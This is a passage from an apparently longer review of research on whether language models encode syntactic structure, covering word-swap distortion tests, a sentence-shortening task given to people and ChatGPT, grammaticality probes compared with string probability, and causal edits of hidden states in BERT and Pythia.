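The gap was smaller in the larger models, except with random shuffles. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. But the larger models had already been trained on huge amounts of ordinary text before they were trained on altered English. They may have learned to decode the alteration and then applied the English they had already learned. In that case, the smaller gap would show that they can adapt to altered text, not that they are insensitive to syntax. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training large models on altered text from the start.

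### Running the swap test on scrambled models

None of these experiments measures distortion. Alleman and colleagues proposed running their swaps of phrases and neighbouring words on models like those Sinha and colleagues have publicly released. Neither Sinha and colleagues nor any of the later papers on scrambled training text described here reports doing this.

If a model trained on fully shuffled sentences reacted no more to a swap that breaks a phrase than to a matched swap that doesn't, the effect in BERT would depend on training with ordered text. That would strengthen the case for syntax but not settle it, because ordered text also teaches a model which words appear next to each other. If the shuffled model showed the full effect, a model could learn the effect without normal word order, for example from which words share a sentence, and the swaps would be much weaker evidence for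 phrase structure. A partial effect would show roughly how much of BERT's reaction doesn't depend on knowledge of word order. In each case, the fair measure is the difference between the effects of the two swaps relative to the total distortion, since a shuffled model may react weakly to any movement of words.

Another of Sinha and colleagues' probes had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 81.8% on the normal model, 58.4% on the fully shuffled one and 57.4% on the random-word one, so the fully shuffled model would probably show little effect. The probe scored 76.1% on the model trained on blocks of four, which is the more useful control because its training data contained plenty of familiar word pairs and short phrases but few whole sentences in order. If distortion grew with tree distance as steeply in that model as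 in the normal one, short stretches of text would be enough to explain Alleman and colleagues' evidence for hierarchy.

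## Asking people and chat models to delete words

Measuring distortion requires a model's internal vectors, which companies don't release for closed models such as ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by having GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences and checking which strings survived. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2025), in *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation in humans and large language models*, had people and chat models shorten sentences and inferred the structure from the words they deleted. People can do the same task as the models, which is rarely possible with tests on vectors.

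The article appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2025. The 2024 preprint, *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation in both Humans and Large Language Models*, had 338 participants, and the published version had 372. The difference of 34 matches the number of second-language speakers that Liu and colleagues added at a referee's request.

### One example, one test sentence

The prompt describes a man called John who has a special way of speaking. Instead of "She had an idea", John would say "she had". The subject has to guess what John would say instead of "We put some orders together". Answering "We put together" deletes the constituent "some orders", while "We put some" deletes "orders together", which isn't a constituent. The prompt doesn't mention deletion or grammar, and the example fits many rules, such as "leave out the object" or "leave out the last two words".

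The remaining words usually form an ungrammatical string, unlike in the deletion test that linguists use. Liu and colleagues intended this because people and language models are used to producing well-formed strings, which are often constituents. If subjects had to keep a constituent, the results might reflect only that habit.

Most of the sentences came from the Penn Treebank and its Chinese counterpart. They had 4 to 15 words (characters in Chinese), with an average below nine, and contained no names, numbers or internal punctuation. In the first experiment, the example always left out a noun phrase directly inside a verb phrase, and the test sentence had a noun phrase somewhere inside its verb phrase. Thirty native speakers of each language took 24 tests each. ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) took 7,200 tests per language, each with no memory of the others.

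The main measure is the constituent rate, the share of answers that delete a complete constituent. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance level by deleting a random run of words from every test sentence, 1,000 times. This level should be fairly low. For example, an eight-word sentence contains 27 strings of two to seven words, and only six of them (22%) are constituents in a binary tree.

### Results for people and ChatGPT

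ChatGPT's constituent rates were above chance in both languages:

| Test sentences | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank, example leaves out a noun phrase | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Treebank, example leaves out any kind of constituent | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Parallel sentences | 0.87 | 0.43 |

With up to five examples instead of one, the rates in the first row rose to 0.78 and 0.52. People's rates on treebank sentences were often below 0.75, but outright wrong deletions were rare. In the first experiment, people deleted a non-constituent of two or more words in about 7% of tests. In another 17%, they deleted nothing but added words, reordered them or left the sentence unchanged.

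The parallel sentences are 60 English sentences and their Chinese translations, written so that both versions have the same structure and word order. In the preprint, people's rates were 0.93 in English and 0.97 in Chinese. ChatGPT came close to the human rate in English but was far behind in Chinese, at 0.43. That figure may have changed in revision. In the *Peer Review File* published with the article, Liu and colleagues describe a rate above 0.7 as comparable to the results on the parallel sentences, which doesn't fit 0.43.

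GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all now old models, also produced broadly similar results on the treebank sentences.

ChatGPT did worst in English when the example removed a prepositional phrase from inside a noun phrase, with a rate below 0.3. Removing "of a personal computer" from "Some found it on the screen of a personal computer" leaves a well-formed sentence, so the example could equally be read as a request to shorten the sentence. ChatGPT often seems to have read it that way, and it cut words in several places in 41% of these tests.

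The preprint's baseline was an LSTM whose only information about language was a fixed vector for each word and the word's position. It did no better than chance after one example and needed about 50, with the correct answers supplied, to match people and ChatGPT. One referee called this baseline uninformative, and another asked for GPT-2, which has the same kind of architecture as ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues then used a GPT-2 with random weights and fixed word vectors, which needed about 100 examples to match ChatGPT and 500 to match people.

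As in the swap experiments on BERT, an untrained model is a weak baseline. Comparing people and ChatGPT with it shows only that they use some knowledge of language, which nobody would doubt. The ordinary trained GPT-2, or a similar model trained on scrambled sentences, would have been a more useful baseline.

### Different rules in English and Chinese

Suppose the example shortens "This boy needs your help" to "This boy needs", and the test sentence is "The accident happened on Saturday night". A subject looking for the same kind of phrase deletes the noun phrase "Saturday night", leaving "The accident happened on". A subject looking for a phrase in the same place, directly inside the verb phrase, deletes "on Saturday night". In English, people and ChatGPT mostly chose the phrase in the same place. In Chinese, both leaned towards the same kind of phrase. Native Chinese speakers switched to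 the English pattern when they took the test in English, so the choice depends on the language of the sentence, not the speaker's first language. The untrained GPT-2 preferred the same kind of phrase in both languages, even after 3,000 examples.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people and models may use different strategies to parse the two languages. The parallel sentences may have a simpler explanation. In many of the Chinese ones, the preposition directly follows the verb and forms a close unit with it, as in "sǐ yú" ("die of") and "zǒu xiàng" ("walk towards"). If readers treat this unit as a single verb, the noun phrase is its object, and both rules select the noun phrase.

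Something like this also happens in English. People and ChatGPT were more likely to keep the preposition when it often goes with the verb, as in "look at". Over 30 sentences, the correlation between the tendency to keep the preposition and the strength of the verb-preposition pair was 0.44 for people and 0.56 for ChatGPT. All 30 sentences have the same parse, so the parse alone can't explain these choices.

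### Rebuilding the tree

A single deletion reveals at most one constituent. To recover a whole tree, Liu and colleagues paired the same test sentence with many examples that left out different kinds of phrase, and pooled the answers. They illustrate the calculation with "John found the cat" and 1,000 imaginary tests:

| String deleted | Times | In [John [found [the cat]]]? | In [[John found] [the cat]]? |
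|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | 530 | Yes | Yes |
| found the cat | 440 | Yes | No |
| John found | 30 | No | Yes |
| Share of deletions explained | | 0.97 | 0.56 |

The first tree explains 970 of the 1,000 deletions (530 + 440), and the second explains 560 (530 + 30). Chart parsing finds the binary tree that explains the largest share of the deletions. Li and Lu used it to find the tree with the lowest distortion.

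Liu and colleagues used real deletions to rebuild sentence trees, 60 per language from ChatGPT's answers and 12 per language from people's. The best trees explained about 80% of the deletions in every case. Both this percentage and the trees' F1 scores against the treebank were significantly higher than for trees built from random deletions. A referee objected to adding up the shares, since probabilities are normally multiplied. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of combining the shares, and three gave similar trees.

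These comparisons are lenient. The 80% measures how well each tree fits the same deletions that produced it, and random deletions are a weak baseline. Right-branching trees would be a stronger baseline in English, and the winning tree for "John found the cat" is right-branching. Liu and colleagues don't report a comparison with right-branching trees, but they do report that the rebuilt trees branched to the right more in English than in Chinese, as the treebank's trees do. A fixed preference for right-branching trees wouldn't produce that difference.

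### Cutting off the end of the sentence

Strings that run to the end of an English sentence are often constituents. In "The accident happened on Saturday night", for example, "happened on Saturday night", "on Saturday night" and "Saturday night" are all constituents. In the parallel sentences, every example also deletes the end of the sentence. A subject could therefore get a high constituent rate by deleting everything after the verb, without representing any phrases. The chance level doesn't account for this, because it is based on deleting strings from anywhere in the sentence. A stricter chance level would be based only on strings that run to the end.

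The same problem affects the test on nonsense sentences. Liu and colleagues replaced the content words of the parallel sentences to make sentences like "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", which ChatGPT can't have seen in training. At first they took the examples from the treebank, and ChatGPT refused to answer more than a third of the English tests, replying for instance that John's speech followed no logical pattern. They then switched to examples closer in structure to the test sentences, and ChatGPT answered most of the time, with a constituent rate above 0.7. But the new examples all deleted everything after the verb, and doing the same in these test sentences always deletes a constituent.

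Another experiment used pairs like "The guy caught the rat with a scar" and "The guy caught the rat with a trap". "The rat with a scar" is a constituent, but "the rat with a trap" is one only if the rat has the trap. If deletions follow the most natural parse, subjects should delete "the rat with a scar" more often than "the rat with a trap". Only proficient second-language speakers of English did so. Native speakers showed no significant difference, and ChatGPT deleted "the rat with a trap" slightly more often. Liu and colleagues conclude that plausibility had little influence on native speakers and ChatGPT. A less favourable explanation is that many of them simply deleted everything after the verb.

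One of the journal's referees similarly complained that "not a constituent" is too weak an alternative to test constituency against. In reply, Liu and colleagues tested how well a classifier could tell real deletions from random ones using just one property of the string, such as constituency, how closely its words are linked in a dependency tree, its length, or where it starts. Constituency worked best, except for ChatGPT in Chinese, where the dependency measures did about as well. This is good evidence that neither length alone nor starting point alone can explain the deletions. But none of the properties directly records whether a string runs to the end of the sentence. The classifier also did better with all the properties together, so constituency doesn't fully explain the deletions.

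### Prompts and training data

ChatGPT's answers varied more with the wording of the prompt than people's did. When a prompt attributed the shortened sentence to a man who had had a stroke, ChatGPT sometimes added "uh" and "um". Its answers were also more grammatical than people's and closer in meaning to the original sentence. Liu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was partly playing a role, or trying to produce a coherent sentence, rather than looking for an abstract rule. It still deleted constituents more often than non-constituents with all six prompts.

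Two referees asked whether ChatGPT might have learned about phrases from parsed text in its training data. OpenAI hasn't disclosed that data, but the worry is reasonable. In *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) searched the Pile, an open collection of training text, and found the treebank label for nouns, in treebank format, about 33,000 times. Rows in that format also give each word's head. The researchers found no sign that their test sentences had leaked. GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the Pile, could still tag parts of speech when numbers replaced the usual labels, so it hadn't only memorised the labels, though its accuracy fell by about a quarter.

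In their replies to the referees, Liu and colleagues offer the nonsense sentences as evidence against memorisation. These rule out memory of the particular sentences, but a model that had learned general rules from treebanks would also pass the test. The effect of pairs like "look at" is more helpful, because the treebank's parses don't distinguish them from other verbs and prepositions. So ChatGPT must have used something besides rules from parsed text, though parsed text may still have contributed. When a referee pressed the point, Liu and colleagues replied that they had meant to show that the results extend to new sentences, not to rule out leakage.

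### Counting word pairs

The linguist Mark Liberman raised a more basic objection in *Latent trees* (2025), a post on the blog Language Log. If the people who write a text group their words into constituents, the groups leave traces in the order of the words, and simple counts can recover them. Liberman's examples come from about a billion words of medical abstracts:

| Phrase | First pair | Second pair | Grouping |
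|---|---|---|---|
| sickle cell anemia | 10,561 | 2,422 | [sickle cell] anemia |
| rat bile duct | 203 | 22,366 | rat [bile duct] |
| cellular drug transport | 262 | 746 | cellular [drug transport] |
| small intestinal activity | 8,723 | 120 | [small intestinal] activity |

"Sickle cell" occurs more than four times as often as "cell anemia", so "sickle" and "cell" belong together in "sickle cell anemia". Nobody has to give the program a grammar. Liberman notes that methods of this kind go back about 70 years.

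The objection exposes a gap in the argument, which doesn't rule out pair counts. According to the published abstract, models relying only on word properties and word positions can't explain the results, but pair counts are neither of these. The untrained GPT-2 could learn pair counts only from a few thousand short sentences, so its failure after one example doesn't exclude them. A reader commenting on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) similarly suggests that a subject might delete the most cohesive string, and that such strings are often constituents. The results for "look at" show that familiar pairs do influence the deletions.

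Pair counts are much less useful for whole sentences. Each of Liberman's phrases has only two possible groupings, while a sentence of eight words has 429 binary trees. Alleman and colleagues found that familiar pairs explained only part of BERT's response to broken phrases. To test whether individual words are too specific for this purpose, Hoover and colleagues measured how strongly the parts of speech of two words depend on each other in BERT. The resulting trees recovered 48% of the treebank's links, only two percentage points more than the trees built from the words themselves. Pair counts should also help little with "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", where most pairs are unfamiliar.

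The objection makes it less surprising that language models contain constituents, which Liberman doesn't deny. But it undercuts the idea that deleting constituents shows a kind of knowledge that statistics couldn't provide. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, warn against the opposite mistake, the "String Statistics Strawman", which is the argument that a model trained on strings of words can represent only the statistics of strings. They point out that people learn language from sound, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only patterns of sound.

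### Behaviour and hidden states

A probe can find a tree that the model never uses. Deletions are part of the model's output, so whatever guides them must affect what the model does. This is the main advantage of the deletion task over probes, and it is why the paper's title includes the words "active use".

A referee questioned the phrase "active language use", because guessing how John would shorten a sentence is a puzzle about language rather than an everyday use of it. Liu and colleagues accepted part of the criticism and replaced the phrase with the claim that the representation can "actively contribute to behavior". They also described their task and probes as complementary. The deletion task can show that structure affects behaviour in one unusual setting, while a probe can examine the model's vectors as it processes ordinary text.

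The referee's distinction matters because, as Futrell and Mahowald suggest, a language model might use an entirely different system to answer explicit questions about language than to produce ordinary text. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) gives the example of models trained only to predict text. The probabilities they assign reveal which sentences are grammatical, yet the models seem unable to judge grammaticality when asked. Young children also use language long before they can make such judgements.

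Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in ChatGPT. Given one or five sample parses, ChatGPT wrote parse trees that matched the treebank about as well as the trees built from its deletions did. But the two methods did not reliably do well on the same sentences (the correlations were below 0.42). The written parses also explained fewer of ChatGPT's deletions, but this proves little because the trees built from those deletions were made to fit them. People's deletions allow a fairer comparison, and the trees built from ChatGPT's deletions explained these better than its written parses did. People and ChatGPT therefore have something in common in this task that the written parses don't capture, although it could be a shared habit of cutting off the end of the sentence.

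The short sentences in the deletion task also don't show how well a model handles deep nesting. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested chat models, without step-by-step reasoning, on sentences with nested clauses. Accuracy fell from about 80% at the first level of complexity to between 24% and 52% at the sixth. From the third level on, the models did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones with the same structure, so they were increasingly guessing from the words. A behavioural test can detect this shift, but finding out what happened to the parse inside the model requires examining its vectors. Accordingly, when Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models represent hierarchical structure, they give more weight to probes and to experiments that edit a model's internal states than to behaviour.

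## Separating ungrammatical from improbable sentences in recent models

A swap that breaks a phrase nearly always makes the sentence less probable too. Alleman and colleagues controlled for how familiar the swapped pairs were, but not for the probability of the whole perturbed sentence. The extra distortion they found in BERT could therefore be caused by low probability, whether or not the sentence is grammatical.

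An ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". It is ungrammatical because "are" should agree with "key", but people often make this slip, and stretches like "cabinets are on the table" are common. The paper contrasts it with a grammatical sentence that hardly anybody has reason to say, about a key so rusted that it won't fit into the keyhole. A model that registered only improbability would react more strongly to the sentence about the rusted key.

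Longer sentences are generally less probable, so a long grammatical sentence can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. This can also happen when both sentences are short. Futrell (2026) reports that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$, so the ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable.

### Message and error in string probability

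Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain such cases by splitting the probability of a string $s$ into two parts:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m,g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here $m$ is the message somebody wants to convey, and $g$ is 1 if they express it grammatically and 0 if they make an error. As a made-up example, suppose people talk about one moon 100 times as often as about several, and one time in 50 they drop the "s" from "emerges". "The moon emerge" would then be about twice as common as the grammatical "The moons emerge". GPT-2 does assign the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability.

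The formula also explains why probability works well for minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" probably convey the same message, so the difference in probability comes mostly from the error. GPT-2 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of such pairs. When Hu and colleagues mixed all the sentences together, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time (an AUC of 0.75), compared with 50% for guessing.

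*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* compares swapping two words with other ways of making a sentence improbable. It changes the ending of sentences like "John was craving a glass of cold water" to "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops", with 50 sentences of each kind. In seven of eight models, the swap lowered the probability about as much as merely odd endings like "cold tears" did, and in the eighth the swap had a smaller effect. In all eight, endings like "cold laptops" lowered the probability more than the swap did.

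These sentences would make a good test of the rival explanation, that distortion tracks improbability rather than syntax. If it does, "cold laptops" should disturb the vectors of the surrounding words more than "water cold" does. If distortion tracks syntax, "water cold" should disturb them more. The paper measures only probabilities, so this comparison still needs to be done.

### A probe trained on damaged sentences

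Wang and colleagues asked whether a model's vectors separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than its probabilities do. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and books on Project Gutenberg and damaged each in one of three ways, much as Cao and colleagues did to train the classifier in their parser.

| Perturbation | Original | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one to five random words | She bursts into tears and walks away. | She bursts into tears fringe and walks away. |
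| Delete one to five words | They allowed this country to be credible. | They allowed to be credible. |
| Shuffle five neighbouring words | It was jolly of you to make up your mind to come. | It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come. |

Some damaged sentences are still grammatical. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a sample of damaged sentences, and it accepted about 6% as grammatical.

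They then trained a linear probe to distinguish original sentences from damaged ones using only the vector at the last position, usually a full stop. In an autoregressive model, only this vector can depend on the whole sentence. They chose the layer by testing the probe on held-out damaged sentences, so the training used no human judgements.

The main test used sentences that linguists had assembled. BLiMP contains 67,000 minimal pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA contains about 10,700 single sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for BLiMP and the AUC for CoLA. Both are rounded midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

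| Model (parameters) | Layer | BLiMP, string probability | BLiMP, probe | CoLA, string probability | CoLA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 10 of 16 | 79 | 84 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 11 of 32 | 78 | 85 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 8 of 26 | 75 | 87 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 18 of 42 | 75 | 88 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 14 of 32 | 78 | 85 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
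| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 15 of 32 | 79 | 80 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The probe did better than string probability in every model, though only barely on BLiMP with OLMo 3. But string probability was more accurate on reflexives like "themselves", where it was right in 98–99% of pairs and the probe in 90–98%. It was also more accurate in all six models on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out a word the reader can supply.

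Wang and colleagues also tested the probe on pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did substantially worse than string probability on these pairs. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't simply detect improbable sentences, since a probe that did so should have done well here.

The probe's scores also correlated only weakly or moderately with string probability (0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and benchmark). But the probe could have used probability if that had helped, since a separate linear model given the same kind of vector explained 51–68% of the variance in sentences' average log probability.

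The English probe also worked to some extent in other languages. With the larger Gemma, its AUC was 0.83 in Swedish, 0.70 in Italian and Japanese, 0.67 in Chinese and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.47 to 0.66 for string probability. But on Dutch minimal pairs, string probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models tested. Probes trained on other languages transferred poorly in the smallest Llama, the only model for which these results were published, with AUCs no higher than 0.60.

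### What the probe could have learned instead

Random insertions add off-topic words, so the probe could have learned to detect incoherence. Deletions leave telegraphic text, and shuffling can put a capital letter in the middle of a sentence, as in "you reading Spencer Have been?". None of these cues would help with "The cats licked itself", so the results on BLiMP show that the probe learned something more general.

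However, a probe trained on damaged sentences could still be detecting improbability rather than ungrammaticality. Nearly every damaged sentence is less probable than its original, so the training data contain the same confound as the swap test. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, reversed this relationship in their training data by taking ungrammatical examples from the most probable fifth of the available sentences and grammatical examples from the least probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn that improbable sentences are grammatical, and should then do no better than chance on ordinary test sentences, and perhaps worse.

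They used an even simpler probe than Wang and colleagues did. It averages the vectors of the grammatical sentences to get $\mu_1$ and those of the ungrammatical sentences to get $\mu_0$, takes the difference $\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, and classifies a new sentence with vector $x$ as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x > 0$. Across 25 autoregressive models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, the reversal lowered a model's average accuracy by at most 3.2 points, so the probes cannot have been relying mainly on the probability of the whole sentence.

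A loss of three points isn't trivial, however, because accuracy was modest to begin with. Even in the five models with the strongest results, successful probes averaged about 67% in English, where guessing gives 50%.

The reversal also does not rule out one form of the rival explanation. "The moon emerge" is a fairly probable string, but "emerge" is still a surprising word after "The moon". A probe could learn to detect words that are surprising in their context, even from ungrammatical sentences that are probable overall. Ruling this out would require grammatical training sentences that contain an equally surprising word.

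Another of Li and Kim's tests comes close to this. They trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, both grammatical and ungrammatical, in which verbs take arguments that make no sense, as in "drink a laptop". Accuracy fell by only about one point on average, so the probes could still detect grammatical errors in sentences that were also surprising for other reasons.

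It is less clear why a model would represent grammaticality. One possible reason is that well-formed sentences tend to appear near each other in the training text, as do garbled ones, so detecting errors helps the model predict what comes next. Researchers have proposed a similar explanation for why models separate true statements from false ones. Li and Kim say it is unknown whether grammaticality clusters this way, but suggest checking in models with public training data.

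### Swaps in autoregressive models

Neither study measures distortion. Repeating Alleman and colleagues' swaps on these models would require changing the measure, because in an autoregressive model a swap can't affect any word before it. For example, swapping "chef" and "tasted" in "The chef tasted the soup." breaks the boundary between the subject and the verb phrase. The table tracks each word to its new position, as the distortion measure does.

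| Word | Words before it, original | Words before it, after the swap | Can its vector change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | none | none | No |
| chef | The | The tasted | Yes |
| tasted | The chef | The | Yes |
| the | The chef tasted | The tasted chef | Yes |
| soup | The chef tasted the | The tasted chef the | Yes |
| . | The chef tasted the soup | The tasted chef the soup | Yes |

Only five vectors can change here, whereas all six could in BERT. The number depends on where the swap is. Swapping "the" and "soup" instead gives "The chef tasted soup the.", in which only the last three can change.

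This could produce a false syntax effect. Suppose every vector that can change moves by the same amount, $c$, whatever the parse. The distortion measure averages the squared changes over all six positions and takes the square root, so it gives $c\sqrt{5/6}$, or $0.91c$, for swapping "chef" and "tasted", and $c\sqrt{3/6}$, or $0.71c$, for swapping "the" and "soup". The swap with the larger tree distance scores 29% higher just because it comes earlier. English subjects usually come early, so the bias could easily affect a whole treebank.

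The moved words are also a problem. "Tasted" has "chef" before it in the original sentence but not after the swap, so its vector changes partly because its context has lost a word. Only "the", "soup" and the full stop have the same words before them in both versions, though in a different order. A fairer measure would average over only the words after the swap. It would also have to compare swaps at the same distance from the words it measures, because Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that a changed word's influence on GPT-2 fades with distance.

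Even then, not all the vectors after a swap reflect an error. "The tasted chef the soup" could still continue grammatically, as in "The tasted chef the soup burned went home", so it becomes definitely ungrammatical only at the full stop. Distortion at "the" or "soup" may reflect how unexpected the words are, but not a definite error.

In 40 of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentences, the word at which the error becomes certain is marked, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Li and Kim trained separate probes on the vectors at the word before the marked one, at the marked word, and at the end of the sentence. In all 25 models, the probes detected ungrammaticality at the marked word and at the end of the sentence, but not at the word before the marked one. A swap test could use the same three positions, with the vector before the error as a check that the measure works.

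### Where the evidence on syntax comes from

Work on recent autoregressive models is still a small part of the literature. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 papers, chosen from 636 candidates published up to July 2025. These papers contain 3,074 separate results, and BERT accounts for 30% of them. Of the papers, 69% test only English and 91% include it.

Most studies examine parse trees, agreement, parts of speech or word order, and far fewer examine negation, ellipsis or what a pronoun can refer to. Models tend to do worse on phenomena that depend on meaning as well as form. On BLiMP, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for several of these phenomena, including quantifiers and the rules for reflexives. Across 113 languages, accuracy was about 6.5 points higher for each step up a scale of digital support for the language.

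The review covers behavioural studies of a model's output, probing studies, and mechanistic studies, which examine internal parts such as layers and neurons. Of the 147 probing studies, 85% reported finding syntactic information, as did 79% of the 140 mechanistic studies. Publication bias may explain some of this agreement, since positive results are easier to publish.

The success of probes also hardly varied between phenomena, although the models' accuracy did. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further reason to doubt probes.

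The review also found that, after allowing for the amount of training data, autoregressive models scored about nine points lower on BLiMP than models of BERT's type. But for models with more than a billion parameters, it found BLiMP scores only for autoregressive ones, so it can't show whether the difference persists at that size.

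## Editing hidden states to test whether encoded syntax is used

To test whether a model's predictions depend on the syntax encoded in its vectors, researchers keep the sentence the same, edit the vectors at some layer (the model's hidden states), and check whether the predictions change in the way the grammar requires. Neither probes nor changes to the input can show this dependence.

A model's vector can contain information that doesn't affect its predictions. For example, a made-up model has to fill the gap in "The skater the officers love □ happy" with "is" or "are", and its vector for the gap consists of two numbers. The noun value is +1 if the nearest noun is singular and −1 if it is plural. The clause value is +1 if the gap is inside the relative clause "the officers love" and −1 if it is outside. The model picks "is" if the noun value is positive and "are" if it is negative. Here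 the nearest noun is "officers", so it wrongly picks "are". A probe could read the clause boundary from the clause value with perfect accuracy, and moving the boundary would change the vector. But flipping the clause value never changes the prediction, so the model doesn't use it.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, ran this kind of test on BERT. In the sentence about the skater, the missing verb is outside the relative clause and should agree with "skater". A verb inside the clause would agree with "officers". If BERT uses the boundary, an edit that marks the verb as inside the clause should make "are" more probable. The method has five steps:

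1. Generate sentences from templates, such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". "Book" is inside a relative clause only in the first. All the verbs are in the past tense, so they don't show whether their subjects are singular or plural.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Its weights define a direction. Remove that direction from the vectors, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until there are eight directions.
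3. Mask the verb in a test sentence, run BERT up to one layer, and split the verb's vector $h$ into its components along the eight directions and a remainder, $h_N$.
4. Give all eight components the sign that means "inside", or all of them the sign that means "outside", and make them four times as large.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

If each $w_k$ is a direction of length 1 that points towards "inside", the edited vector is

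$$h^{\pm} = h_N \pm 4\sum_{k=1}^{8} |w_k \cdot h|\, w_k.$$

A component of −0.5, for example, becomes +2 in the "inside" version and −2 in the "outside" version.

Before the edit, BERT gave the wrong verb form 8% of the probability it divided between "is" and "are". In the standard small BERT, the "inside" edit raised this share most at layer 7, by 14 points. The "outside" edit lowered it most at layer 6, by 2 points, which was within the margin of error. The "outside" edit had little room to help because BERT already preferred the correct form in 95% of sentences. In the sentences BERT had got wrong, this edit lowered the wrong form's share by 16 points.

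Damage to the vector is an unlikely explanation for these results, although it could cause errors and could even help with the sentences BERT had got wrong, by pushing the two probabilities towards 50%. Ravfogel and colleagues found no significant change when both nouns had the same number, as in "The officers that love the skaters", or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions had only very small effects, which didn't follow the predicted pattern.

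The study also found that, at every layer above layer 0, a probe could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a word was inside a relative clause. But only edits in layers 5 to 8 changed agreement as English grammar predicts. High probe accuracy at layer 2 or layer 11 is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses this information there.

A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Each edit changes only the verb's vector at one layer. After an edit at layer 2, later layers could recover the true boundary from the other words, and by layer 11 the verb's vector may already contain the choice between singular and plural. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that their edits are linear while BERT's layers are not, so a feature could matter in ways the method misses.

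Directions learned from one type of relative clause also changed agreement in sentences with other types, though less strongly, so BERT's representation of the boundary seems partly general and partly specific to each type. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about agreement. It found that models use two distinct mechanisms, depending on the sentence's structure, and rely on similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures.

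### Transplanting a gap between constructions

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes earlier. Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after "liked" a gap. If "that" replaces "who", the verb still needs an object, so the next word could be "him" but not a full stop. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, asked whether models process such sentences with a shared mechanism. They compared seven constructions, including these four:

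| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | full stop / him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | full stop / the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it |

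They used Pythia, a family of open autoregressive models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The experiment takes the vector $s$ from a source sentence with a gap and the vector $b$ from a base sentence without one, at the same layer and position. It then transfers only the component along a single direction $a$, of length 1:

$$b' = b + \big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

If the component along $a$ is 3 in the source and −1 in the base, the edit adds $4a$ to the base and changes nothing else. Boguraev and colleagues learned $a$ from matched pairs of sentences, adjusting it until the edited model predicted the source's next word. They kept the model's weights fixed.

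A direction learned from some constructions also worked on others. For instance, one can apply a direction learned from embedded questions to "It was clear that the man liked" and check whether the model now expects a full stop. In sentences with one clause, this transfer was significantly stronger than in either of two controls at every position. The controls were subject-verb agreement and a contrast between verbs like "ran" and "liked", which also call for a full stop and "him" respectively but involve no gap. The second control matters because a direction that simply made full stops more probable would have passed the main test.

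Mechanisms tended to transfer from common constructions to rare ones, though with so few constructions this is only a rough pattern. Relative clauses were an exception, since they were the most common construction but transferred poorly to the rest. Transfer was also stronger when both sentences had "who" or both had "what", though most accounts of these constructions treat this difference as irrelevant to their structure.

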